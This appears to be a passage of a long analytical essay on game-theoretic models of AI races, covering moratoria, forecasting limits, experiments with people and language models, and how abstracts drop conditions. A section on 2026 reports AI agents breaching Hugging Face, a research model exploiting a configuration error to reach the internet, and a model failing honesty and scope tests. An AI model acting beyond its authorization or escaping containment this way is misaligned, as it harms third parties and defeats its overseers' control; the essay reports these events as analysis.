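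The suicide region depends on how unequally the states share the prize. Tan's two thresholds imply that the region exists only if D exceeds SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), although the paper prints a different condition that depends on V. If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. In the example with D = 100, the region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 45%.

The cancellation also requires both systems to be equally dangerous. Tan considers a state that thinks its own system is safer. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the threshold for leading in the example falls from 20 to zero. The more such a state fears disaster, the more eager it is to deploy first, to stop a rival it considers less careful.

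But if the rival's chance of success is 0.6, the threshold in the same formula rises from 20 to 40, and doubling D raises it further, to 60. In that case, a large potential disaster does make a state hold back. This is also why a runner-up in the Oxford model may let a careful leader win.

### Why fear has opposite effects

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium is more likely to be stable when states think losing control would do more harm. Tan, by contrast, concludes that greater harm deters no one and enlarges the suicide region. Tan therefore expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, to do little good unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

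The difference comes from what each model allows a state to expect of its rival. Tan compares leading with following, and somebody deploys AGI in both cases, so the comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, both states in the example would prefer it to leading, which is worth −30 to them. A state confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too, and a larger D would give it more reason to do so. States face the same choice in Trust.

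Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

There is also a standard argument for expecting deployment. If AGI keeps getting more valuable, deploying it will eventually be worthwhile for somebody. Each state will want to act just before the other does, so they may keep bringing the date forward until they reach the suicide region. But Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future research, so the paper does not prove that the date would move that far. It also does not consider whether states could respond to each other's conduct, as the firms in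 Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

Tan allows for one kind of reassurance. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leader could ignore the threat of being overtaken and would again take the cost of disaster into account.

An effect very like cancellation also appears in the model by Roussel and colleagues when luck matters little. A state that pauses while its rival races reduces the danger only because it may still win. If the states are level and σ = 0.05, it wins only about 5% of the time, and pausing alone is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 53. The required C quickly becomes enormous as σ falls further. But if the rival has also paused, at σ = 0.05 a state will keep to the moratorium if C exceeds about 2.2. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a state whose rival might stop, but hardly at all if the rival is certain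 to race.

### Who believed it was impossible

By Grüne-Yanoff's standard, the value of these models depends on whether anyone was confident of the claims they undermine. The Oxford model refutes the claim that rational teams would never risk a disaster they all fear. Few game theorists could have believed this, because they already knew the prisoner's dilemma, but the result might surprise someone unfamiliar with such games. A specialist would learn more from the finding that giving the teams more information can increase the danger.

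The moratorium model addresses arguments from identifiable opponents of a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues cite the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for the argument that each state has an incentive to continue even if both would be better off stopping, and quote a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

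But Roussel and colleagues present the think tank's warning as an objection to a unilateral moratorium, and their model largely supports that objection. In the model, a state level with its rival should pause while the rival races only if C is above 8.9. As they describe it, Aschenbrenner's argument is about what actual states now stand to gain. Someone could accept that argument and also accept that states would stop if they feared catastrophe enough. The model refutes only the stronger claim that a moratorium could never be in a state's interest, and Roussel and colleagues quote nobody who makes that claim.

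Others had already argued the opposite, that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. Roussel and colleagues credit this view to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and separately to Robin Young. The new model adds a way to calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be for restraint to be rational. These thresholds are probably more useful than the proof that a moratorium is possible, though they depend on the model's assumptions about the 15% risk and the speed gained by taking it.

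Tan calls the belief that a large enough disaster would deter a race "a widely held intuition" but names nobody who holds it. The closest match is Roussel and colleagues' argument that fear of catastrophe can produce restraint.

Tan also writes that once a race is under way, "the only rational choice for a player is to race". That is itself an impossibility claim, since it implies that rational states could not hold back. It is true in the model if the rival is sure to deploy. If it means that rational states could never stop once they have begun, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria count against it, because firms in their model can slow down at any point in the race.

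### Accepting both possibilities

The claim that a race could end in disaster is consistent with the claim that the rivals could stop, because both are claims about what is possible. Someone who accepts both can't be confident that competition makes a reckless race unavoidable, or that fear of disaster will prevent one.

The two results do not imply that disaster and restraint are equally likely. Counting the models on each side would not help estimate how likely each outcome is, because the number of models depends partly on which questions theorists find interesting.

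Comparing the models shows which facts to look for. Grüne-Yanoff gives an example from biology. In 1971 Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could lead large fish to spare the small cleaner fish that eat their parasites. His explanation required, among other things, that cleaners be hard to find and that each large fish return to the same one. He had not established that these conditions held, but marine biologists then knew what to check.

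It would help to know whether each state in an AI race believes its rival would continue if it stopped, and whether it thinks the rival's system would be more dangerous than its own. Researchers can investigate both beliefs before any race has finished.

A how-possibly explanation could also change these beliefs. Suppose two level states are in Trust, with C = 5. A government that reads Tan's paper and concludes that its rival is bound to race will race too. If the rival expects this, its best response is also to race, although both states would have kept to a moratorium if each had trusted the other to.

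## What a race model needs before it can forecast

A government that has to judge whether its rival would stop racing needs a forecast, and a list of possibilities is little help. Gibbard and Varian distinguish casual from econometric applications of a model, and forecasters mostly rely on the econometric kind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the space race is a casual application. A model applied casually should be simple, because people have to understand the explanation and there is no point in closely fitting something nobody has measured. In an econometric application, researchers measure at least some of the model's quantities and try to match them closely, so they tolerate more complexity. Economists use large econometric models to forecast how an economy will perform.

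Gibbard and Varian add that most econometric models grew out of simpler ones, and that the simple model generally determines what to measure. On this view, the Oxford model could be an early stage of a forecasting model if someone can find real quantities that match its parameters.

### Why correct conclusions are not enough

Someone might hope to skip the measurement and trust whichever race model has been right so far. This is close to the view that Gibbard and Varian attribute to Friedman, and they think he was partly right. Assuming no air resistance works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather, and we can tell when the assumption is good enough only by checking whether its conclusions are accurate.

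But they argue that anyone who uses a model as an approximation is also claiming something about cases not yet checked. The claim is that some degree of accuracy in the assumptions would make the conclusions as accurate as we need in *any* situation to which the model could apply, and that the assumptions are that accurate in this one. Someone who has checked the conclusions only for balls has no reason to trust them for feathers.

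A forecast about the final stretch of an AI race has to extend a model beyond the conditions in which it was tested. A race model might correctly predict the timing of product launches for three years because laboratories weigh risk against rivalry as the model assumes, or because they all like to launch before the same conferences. Only in the first case would its success be evidence about a race that could end in catastrophe.

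Gibbard and Varian allow that false assumptions can be harmless if the errors aren't systematic. Managers make mistakes in both directions, and across thousands of firms the mistakes may cancel out. They are much less likely to cancel out among three or four labs, where one unusually reckless lab could decide the outcome.

### Finding real values for e and μ

In the Oxford model, enmity, e, is the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win the race itself rather than lose to a perfectly safe rival. This is because a team that wins with a risk p of disaster gets 1 − p on average, and a team that loses to a perfectly safe rival gets 1 − e. One could ask the head of a laboratory for e, but few would answer honestly, and the board, investors and staff might give different answers.

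The parameter μ is the range of ability among teams divided by the speed a team loses by taking every precaution. If the strongest team could finish ten months before the weakest, and taking every precaution would delay a team by five months, μ would be 2. But nobody knows what complete safety would involve, let alone how long it would take.

A forecast needs more than a rough guess at μ. When e = 0.5 and two teams each know their own ability, letting them see each other's as well lowers the risk if μ is 1 but raises it from 19% to 23% if μ is 2. An analyst whose estimate was off by a factor of two could therefore recommend the wrong policy on openness.

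### A race model with every number filled in

Gan's model has a value for every parameter, so it may look like an econometric application. The table lists the main inputs and their sources.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Risk if government caps each company's assessed risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
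| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Computing power for capability research when racing | 50% | Imposed by Gan |
| Computing power for safety research | 5% | Gan's assumption |
| Time for computing power to double | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the danger in the second half of the capability scale | 75% | Gan's assumption |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
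| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Gan's assumption |
| Safety knowledge gained | 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the 40% risk |
| Effect of a head start on the odds of winning | 0.075 a month | Gan's fit to the 50% research share |

None of these values is a measurement of a laboratory. Even the fitted ones depend on judgements, because Gan adjusted them until the model reproduced other numbers in the table. The last value means that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5. Gan chose it to match the assumed research share, so the model can't provide evidence that racing laboratories would choose that share.

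With these inputs, a common rule on research would cut the research share from 50% to 0.06% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the laboratories chose separately but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the research share would be 0.33% and the risk 12%. Removing the contest for the prize would therefore achieve 91% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

The other cause of the gap is that each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. If Gan removes this cause first, the contest explains 39% of the gap, and its average share over the two orders of removal is 65%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. A single judgement about the danger can therefore change which cause looks more important.

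The model is also sensitive to how much a head start matters. Halving that value cuts the research share to 8% and the risk to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk to 81%. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value for the head start makes the racing laboratories choose 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%, though a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future they had in mind.

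Even the number of companies in the race is a judgement. Five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. If all five count as racers and the other inputs stay as they are, research in the model takes 95% of computing power and nothing is left for customers, which is plainly not how these companies operate.

In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. After a small cut, however, forecasting even whether rivals would slow down or speed up requires knowing the size of the prize. Gan assumed that it was exactly half of the industry's final value. Rivals would slow down if it were larger and speed up if it were smaller.

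Gan acknowledges the model's limits. Each laboratory keeps the same research share throughout, safety effort is fixed, and income from customers doesn't affect a laboratory's choices. Computing power grows at a set rate, and having more of it doesn't speed up safety learning.

Gan uses the model to consider the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. If the accord led every laboratory to double the share of computing power it uses for safety to 10%, in the model the share for research would rise from 50% to 59% and the share left for customers would fall from 45% to 31%. Outsiders could check this prediction if companies published how they use their computing power. Real laboratories would probably increase research by less than the model implies, because they would lose income by leaving less computing power for customers, and the model omits that loss.

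### People in a race game

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would need evidence that people behave as the equilibrium requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as heads of rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

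Players also earned more points in every round by choosing Unsafe, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment) times the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

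Fernández Domingos and Han analyse four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies lead both players to choose Unsafe in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start Safe and copy each other, so they stay Safe throughout.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) also simulated a population in which players imitate more successful strategies. They report how often players choose Unsafe at the simulation's main settings. The table lists these rates alongside each player's expected points in a game of average length, which are calculated from the rules.

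| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% |

The 340 people who finished the experiment behaved very differently from the simulated players. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference, whereas unsafe play in the simulation falls from 98% to 2%. They also could not predict a player's choices from a separate test of willingness to take risks. Across all three treatments, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The simulation comes closer to their behaviour when its players imitate success only weakly and often switch strategy at random.

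One later prediction was correct. After the first wave of the experiment, an updated model implied clearer differences at a lower maximum risk, so the researchers added the 10% treatment. People chose Unsafe more often in that treatment, by about a third of a standard deviation. The tables and discussion agree on this difference, though one figure caption reverses it. A race model needs predictions like this, made before the data come in, to build a track record.

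The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. This would count against using the Oxford model as a forecast, since its teams choose once and can't respond to each other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these analyses were exploratory and don't isolate causes.

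They also point out that the danger in their game is private, unlike in the Oxford model. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to rivalry, but not to a disaster they would share.

### Language models in the same game

Language models would be a cheap substitute for human players if they behaved like people. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves and compared the results with the human data.

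| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano plays differently from people, even though it looks almost human on this measure. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' records into eleven common patterns. People's records included all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them. The opponent's last move was very useful for predicting people's choices but of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

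Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk, 10%, and almost never at the highest, 90%. Its average of 33% Unsafe suggests that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%, where the simulation gives 98% Unsafe. Two players who could agree on a strategy would make the same choices, because both do slightly better with Unsafe at 10% and much better with Safe at 60% and 90%. Such agreement may be unusually easy when a model plays a copy of itself.

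Pham and colleagues don't treat the difference between the simulation and the language models as a failed test of equilibrium. The simulation describes how strategies spread through a population, whereas the language models only responded to prompts.

It is also unclear how well some language models can follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They also replaced the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, then retold the game as a different story. The retelling changed the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but had no effect when Q meant Safe. Larger models might do better, but the full test covered only this model.

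Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, had an even larger effect. It raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. A language model's forecast of what a laboratory director would do might therefore mostly reflect the character described in the prompt.

Even without such instructions, at each level of risk some people almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe. An average might predict the behaviour of a thousand companies reasonably well, but someone forecasting a race among three needs to know what each company is like.

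### The pauses of 2026

How real laboratories behave is better evidence about them than any game. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

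In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

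These events would count heavily against a forecast, made in June, that no leading laboratory would interrupt its training for safety while rivals were close behind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle", so the competition was continuing. A forecast that laboratories would stop only briefly would have been accurate.

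The Oxford model can't produce either forecast without values for e and μ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause when they get slightly ahead of safety research and continue once it catches up, which looks rather like what OpenAI did. But for some levels of danger the model also has an equilibrium in which the firms never pause, so it could have fitted an uninterrupted race just as well.

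To earn credit for a prediction, a modeller would have to choose the parameters and the equilibrium in advance. Each time a laboratory announces a pause, for example, the modeller might state the probability that a rival will bring forward a launch within a month. A common scoring method counts 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference from the stated probability. A lower average is better. If the modeller said 80% on twenty occasions and the event happened on twelve, the average would be 0.28. Someone with no model who said 50% every time would have done better, with an average of 0.25.

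OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of what a laboratory would do if the harm fell mainly on others, because OpenAI faced much of the danger itself, as players in the experiment do. The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had customers, courts and regulators to worry about. Bloomberg quotes its complaint that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which is both a safety problem and a defect in a product that businesses pay for.

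A laboratory's written policy of pausing only when it has a clear lead over competitors would be closer to the Oxford model, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead when capabilities are public. But the policy would show only what the laboratory intended, so a forecaster would still have to see whether the laboratory paused when it was ahead and continued when it wasn't.

The pauses offer some support for the assumption that caution slows a laboratory down. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI has an interest in appearing to make sacrifices, and a forecaster would need to know how many months it lost. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after cancelling the earlier version, and said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. If that comparison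 is fair, the delay may have done little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position.

All this barely affects the claim that a race *could* lead every developer to take almost no precautions. A company that stops for a few weeks doesn't make such a race impossible, and the claim would have been no better supported if OpenAI had never stopped. Only a fact that ruled such races out would undermine it, such as that caution never slows a developer down.

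The pauses do show, without any model, that a leading laboratory can interrupt its training in the middle of a commercial race.

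## How qualitative results come to be read as forecasts

Race models still lack what they need to make forecasts, but a reader can turn a model's result into a forecast by changing a few words. Each row below starts with a true statement about the Oxford model and ends with a claim about real laboratories that the model doesn't support.

### Five changes of wording

| Change | True of the model | After the change |
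|---|---|---|
| "Can" becomes "will" | Teams that all fear a disaster can end up taking almost no precautions. | Laboratories racing to build AI will end up taking almost no precautions. |
| A scope condition disappears | Two teams that know their own ability face more risk if they also learn each other's, provided e is 0.5 and μ is above 5/3. | Laboratories face more risk if they learn each other's ability. |
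| A comparative static becomes a trend | Of two otherwise identical races, the more hostile one is at least as dangerous. | The race is getting more dangerous every year, because the laboratories are growing more hostile. |
| A probability in the model becomes an estimate of real risk | With two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 and public abilities, the probability of disaster is 41.7%. | Two laboratories that know each other's strength have a 42% chance of causing a disaster. |
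| An equilibrium becomes a prediction of conduct | With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, neither team gains by changing its safety alone if the leader chooses 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. | A laboratory with a small lead will take less than half the precautions it could. |

One example is enough to show that teams *can* end up reckless, but showing that laboratories *will* requires ruling out every other outcome, including those in which they stop. Tan moves from the first claim to the second in the introduction to the model of the suicide region, writing that fear of preemption will dominate both sides' thinking and that "the result will be an AGI arms race". In the model, that follows only if each side is sure the other will deploy and the prize is large enough.

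A missing scope condition is harder to notice than a changed verb, because nothing in the shortened sentence shows that the result had one. A government that relied on the shortened sentence would keep teams from learning each other's ability even in races where knowing it would make them safer.

Inferring a trend from a comparative static requires evidence that the parameter is changing and that other parameters aren't changing in ways that cancel the effect. Roussel and colleagues supply part of this evidence for their result that a moratorium becomes easier to sustain as C, the cost of a catastrophe, rises. Under the heading "The Increasing Likelihood of a Stable Moratorium", they cite open letters, statements by researchers and opinion polls to argue that governments and the public increasingly fear such a catastrophe.

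They do say that C has to rise relative to the other parameters. Suppose two level states, with W = 1, raise their estimate of C, the cost of catastrophe, from 1.8 to 2.0. If σ, the role of luck, stays at 0.1, a mutual pause is an equilibrium at both values. But luck may matter less as the technology becomes better understood. If σ meanwhile falls to 0.05, a mutual pause requires C to be about 2.2, so it stops being an equilibrium even though both states fear a catastrophe more than before.

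### A probability that nobody in the race would use

The 41.7% in the table is an average over all the pairs of abilities the two teams could have been randomly assigned. When abilities are public, the teams know the size of the lead, and the model gives a separate risk for each size. With e = 0.5, the risk is 60% if the lead is 0.2, and zero if the lead is 0.5 or more. Even someone who believed every assumption would therefore use the risk for the known lead instead of the 41.7%.

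In an online discussion of the Oxford report, one reader noticed that the risk is zero for two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, provided skill matters enough compared with enmity. The reader suggested that society might get close to this case by registering all AI research and routing all communication through an authority. The reader thought the risk would not really be zero, because the calculation was only a first-order approximation, and wanted the exact value, "as that might still be too high".

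The model's zero risk is exact. Armstrong and colleagues use an approximation only to work out how a tiny cut in safety would affect a team's prospects, and this is enough to locate the equilibrium, in which both teams choose complete safety. Refining the calculation would not change the figure or give the reader the risk in a real race, which is what they wanted.

The proposed authority wouldn't create the zero-risk case either. It could stop teams from learning about each other, but each team would still know something about its own ability. The teams would then be in the private-information race, where the risk never quite reaches zero.

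A few words at the start of a sentence may be all that keeps readers from taking a model's result as a forecast. The main numerical claim in Gan's abstract begins "In an illustrative calibrated takeoff model". Anyone who quotes the sentence without those words presents the scenario's 18 and 69 months as claims about real laboratories.

Descriptions of equilibria can mislead in a similar way. Roussel and colleagues warn that game theory doesn't predict the other player's choice, but they also write that, when both states race, fear of being overtaken is "forcing a mutual and potentially ruinous race", and elsewhere that the laggard "becomes desperate". Their formulas contain only payoffs and best responses. A reader who remembers the desperate laggard better than the warning will read the result as a prediction of how a government will behave.

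### The exception missing from the abstract

A result can lose its conditions in the paper that first reports it. Armstrong and colleagues state their result about information at different strengths within eight pages. In the introduction, they write that extra information "can exacerbate the danger". In the abstract, they write that it "increases the risks", and that the danger grows the more the teams know about each other and about themselves. In Section 3.3, they give an exception, which is that public information can be safer than private when μ and enmity are both low. In the conclusion, they repeat the unqualified claim that more information increases the risk.

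They were more careful about the number of teams. In the conclusion, they write that having fewer teams gives better outcomes "in most situations", which allows for the private-information races in which extra teams help. The next paragraph, on information, has no such qualification.

The abstract uses the word "can" only for the effects of extra teams and extra enmity. Enmity needs that qualification least of the three factors, because more enmity never lowers the risk in the model.

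Lack of space probably doesn't explain why the abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" omits the exception to its claim that information increases risk. "Teams are safest when they know nothing, but learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk" is shorter than the published sentence. The exception wouldn't have needed symbols either, since the abstract already describes μ in plain words as the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. Perhaps the simpler claim was more striking. The abstract introduces it with "Surprisingly", and few readers would be surprised to hear that knowing about rivals sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

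In a sentence added to the abstract in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a more realistic model might give a different answer, but they don't mention that their own model already does.

Other modellers have shortened their own results in much the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues study how the danger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In the body of their article, they say that public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high, and they give an inequality for μ in the limiting case. In the abstract, they write that public information is less risky "except under high decisiveness". Many readers will infer that public information is riskier whenever decisiveness is high. But in the Oxford model, where the highest score always wins, decisiveness is as high as it can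 be, and public information is still safer in part of the range.

The inequality seems to contain a misprint, which anyone who copied it exactly would repeat. It has a cube where the Oxford formulas give a square. When e is 0.5, this moves the point where public information becomes riskier from 5/3 to about 2.4.

Fudenberg and Koh write in their abstract that low risk "induces perpetual racing" across all the equilibria they consider, but in their introduction this result also requires a condition on how heavily firms discount the future. Gan's summary of the paper, that low risk "sustains" perpetual racing, is more accurate than the abstract. It makes the weaker claim that firms which expect each other to race have no reason to stop, and this is true without the extra condition.

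An abstract can also include the conditions on its result. Gan claims that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, and the same sentence includes the assumption about the industry's total hazard that the claim depends on. The sentence is readable even though the condition is longer than the claim.

### What later writers made of the result

Later writers cite the Oxford model for two claims, that knowing more raises the danger and that the desire to finish first leads developers to neglect safety. The second claim is less surprising and loses less when summarized.

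The comparison should also include three other works. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an earlier version of the study by Emery-Xu and colleagues. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's self-interest. *AI race*, a wiki entry, discusses whether the model's result could itself do harm.

| Source | How it puts the result | Condition attached |
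|---|---|---|
| **On information** | | |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2016 abstract | Information "increases the risks" | Lessons depend on more realistic models agreeing |
| Bova and colleagues | Three information cases, with no ranking of their danger | Only the public case is used |
| *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Public information is "more dangerous" than private | Only under high decisiveness |
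| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Public information is "more risky" than private | High enmity |
| Roussel and colleagues | Information hazards "increase the likelihood" of catastrophe | None |
| *AI race* | "No information is safer" | None |
| **On neglect of safety** | | |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Authors "have argued for" the assumption that racing increases risks | None |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | First-mover advantages "can make unsafe development individually attractive" | An advantage to moving first |
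| Fudenberg and Koh | The incentive to finish first "can induce developers to sacrifice safety" | Static games with once-and-for-all decisions |
| Gan | The value of arriving first "can weaken safety incentives" | An advantage to arriving first |

The three works that use "can" all cite the claim about neglecting safety. Ten passages not chosen at random can't show whether this pattern is general or how often writers omit the conditions on a result. They do show that the same model gets both careful and careless summaries, sometimes within months of each other.

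Roussel and colleagues leave out the most. They explain information hazards as "knowing too much about a rival's progress", but the exception in the Oxford model applies to this part of the result. "Progress" also differs slightly from "ability", though Armstrong and colleagues use "progress" in their own conclusion.

The omission doesn't weaken Roussel and colleagues' argument, because both states in their moratorium model know how far apart they are, and the paper never compares this with a case in which they don't. But it would do harm if someone deciding whether laboratories should share their results took that one sentence as a summary of the evidence.

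Emery-Xu and colleagues restate the Oxford result with its condition on enmity, then write that they find, by contrast, that public information can be either safer or riskier. Armstrong and colleagues had already found this. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that whether public information is safer also depends on decisiveness. In the case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the safer option once their decisiveness parameter drops below 6. At 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins about 77% of the time. A new condition matters more for policy than rediscovering the old exception, but a reader who knew the Oxford report only from its abstract couldn't tell which of the two Emery-Xu and colleagues had contributed.

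Bova and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing no conclusion about which of the three information cases is safest. They list the cases and explain that they will use only public information because it is easier to present, so readers at least know that the results about windfall clauses come from races in which everyone's ability is public.

The wiki entry *AI race* correctly describes the model, in which having no information is always at least as safe as the alternatives. It warns that if this became widely known, teams might adopt a culture of secrecy and find it harder to trust each other, a concern Armstrong and colleagues also raise in a footnote. But a team that turned to secrecy because of this result would have misunderstood it. Secrecy only hides a team's ability from other teams, and this is the most dangerous of the model's three information cases when μ is low and enmity is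 moderate.

*Against racing to AGI* shows another way a model can gain authority through citation. It cites Armstrong and colleagues among those who have argued that racing increases risks because developers sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. Armstrong and colleagues derive how much safety teams will give up, but they assume that giving it up brings an advantage, so their paper is not evidence that caution slows developers down.

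The word "can" keeps a summary true but isn't enough to make it useful. Someone who knows the Oxford model only from Gan's phrase knows that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, but not when it does. Fudenberg and Koh's summary is the most informative of the three because it specifies games in which firms decide once and for all. This gives a reader who sees that real companies keep changing their plans a reason to look for a different model.

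Some readers put back a missing qualification. In the same online discussion of the Oxford report, another reader was glad the abstract said that more information "can" increase the risk, but the abstract makes the stronger claim that it does.

### A table and a formula

Rubinstein has some evidence that people respond differently to a problem when it is presented as mathematics. In 2004 he asked Israeli students to imagine being vice president of a pest control company with 196 non-permanent workers. A recession had cut profits, though the company was still making money, and the students had to recommend how many of these workers to keep. Keeping all 196 would bring an annual profit of 0.4 million shekels, while keeping 100 would bring the maximum, 2 million.

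Some students saw a table with seven options and the profit from each. Rubinstein reports the answers of the 764 who chose to keep at least 100 workers.

| Students shown the table | Number | Chose the highest profit | Kept every worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, Hebrew University | 94 | 49% | 6% |
| Economics, Tel Aviv University | 130 | 45% | 13% |
| MBA | 172 | 33% | 12% |
| Law | 216 | 27% | 13% |
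| Mathematics | 64 | 16% | 11% |
| Philosophy | 88 | 13% | 36% |

Another 298 students got a formula instead of the table. Under the formula, keeping x workers brings a profit of 2√x − 0.1x − 8 million shekels, which gives much the same profits as the table and has the same maximum. About 75% of these students chose the highest profit, with no large differences between groups.

Rubinstein gave the formula only to students in economics, mathematics and the MBA programme, so a fair comparison excludes law and philosophy students. In the three groups that received both versions, about 37% of the students who saw the table chose the highest profit, roughly half the share among those who saw the formula. Among mathematics students, the share rose from 16% with the table to about 75% with the formula. Rubinstein assigned the versions at random within each group, so differences between the students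 are unlikely to explain the gap.

Rubinstein concludes that presenting the problem formally seems to hide the complexity of the real situation from most students, including those who study mathematics. This is plausible, but the two versions differed in more than formality. Every row of the table stated how many workers would lose their jobs, such as "96 workers to be laid off" beside the most profitable option, while the formula mentioned only the workers who would stay. Some students may also have taken the formula as a request to find its maximum, and simply reported it.

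Either explanation is relevant to race models. A reader who works out that safety is μ/(en) is attending to three symbols, and the expression doesn't show that the teams can't talk to each other or change their minds. Someone reading a description of the same race in words might ask why the teams don't do either.

The survey didn't test forecasting, because Rubinstein asked for a recommendation. Many of the students who chose to keep only 100 workers later said they thought a real vice president would lay off fewer people. They could find the formula's best answer without believing that anyone would act on it. A test of forecasting would have to give some readers the Oxford abstract as printed and others a version with the exception restored, then ask both groups how much the danger would change if real laboratories shared what they knew.

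## Whether a proof of possibility can guide policy

A reader who makes none of these mistakes may conclude only that sharing results *could* make an AI race more dangerous. That reader may still have to advise a government on whether laboratories should share their results. A sceptic would say that the conclusion is no help, and could argue from three premises:

1. An existence proof shows only that an outcome can occur.
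2. To choose between two policies, a government needs some idea of how likely the outcome is under each.
3. An existence proof contains no information about likelihood.

If all three premises are true, a government can't use an existence proof to choose a policy without a separate judgement of likelihood. The first and third premises follow from what an existence proof is, so anyone who wants to resist the argument has to dispute the second or find a use for the proof that leaves the choice of policy to other evidence.

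### What can happen and what must happen

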